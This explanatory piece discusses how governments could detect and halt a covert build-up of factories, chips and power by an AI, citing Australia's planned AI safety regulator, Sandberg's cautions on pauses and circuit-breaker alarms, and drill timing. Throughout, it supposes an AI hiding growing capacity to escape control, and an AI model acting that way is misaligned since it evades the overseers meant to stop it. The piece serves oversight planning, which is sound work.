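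Two months after OpenAI's email, Australia had a plan but not the powers to carry it out. On 10 November, 61 days after the email, the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator and accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. But officials are only asked to consider deadlines for reporting incidents, and the recommendations set no rule or starting date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The laws are due in 2027.

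Sandberg notes that waiting in a dangerous situation can be worse than taking a risk to get out of it. Extra time helps most with problems that people solve through experience and may help less with those that require foresight. A pause that stops the visible factories while a hidden one keeps growing could leave people worse off.

### What has to be ready

People can agree in advance on which signs of a build-up would count as an alarm. Stock exchanges do this with *circuit breakers*, rules that halt trading automatically after certain events. Sandberg warns that such rules give false alarms if they measure the wrong thing, miss any danger they don't describe, and can create a false sense of security. An alarm that combined power use, construction and purchases would be harder to evade than one based on a single figure.

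Someone also has to receive the alarm and have the authority to act on it. A staffed phone line would have saved most of the 36 hours that OpenAI's email spent in an inbox. Australia's planned regulator could punish companies that fail to report incidents "rapidly". *Australia steps up response to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the laws may also bring stricter oversight of data centres, which would give the government some control over the hardware. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people with the skills for this work.

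The response to a suspected build-up should start with steps that do little economic harm and are easy to reverse, because early evidence is usually weak. Halting all growth for a month would leave an economy that doubles yearly about 6% smaller than it would have been. A government could pause permits for new factories first, then hold back shipments of chips, and cut electricity only if the evidence grew stronger. It would need the legal authority to take each step and a way to carry it out without relying on the AI it is trying to stop. Rival countries would have to agree in advance on how to inspect each other's sites, since a crisis leaves little time to negotiate.

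Governments could rehearse all of this to find out how long it takes, and then work out how sensitive their monitoring has to be. If a build-up doubles every six weeks and the drill takes three months from first alarm to full stop, they would have to notice the build-up by the time it reaches 22% of the dangerous size. If the drill takes six months, they would have to notice it by 5%.
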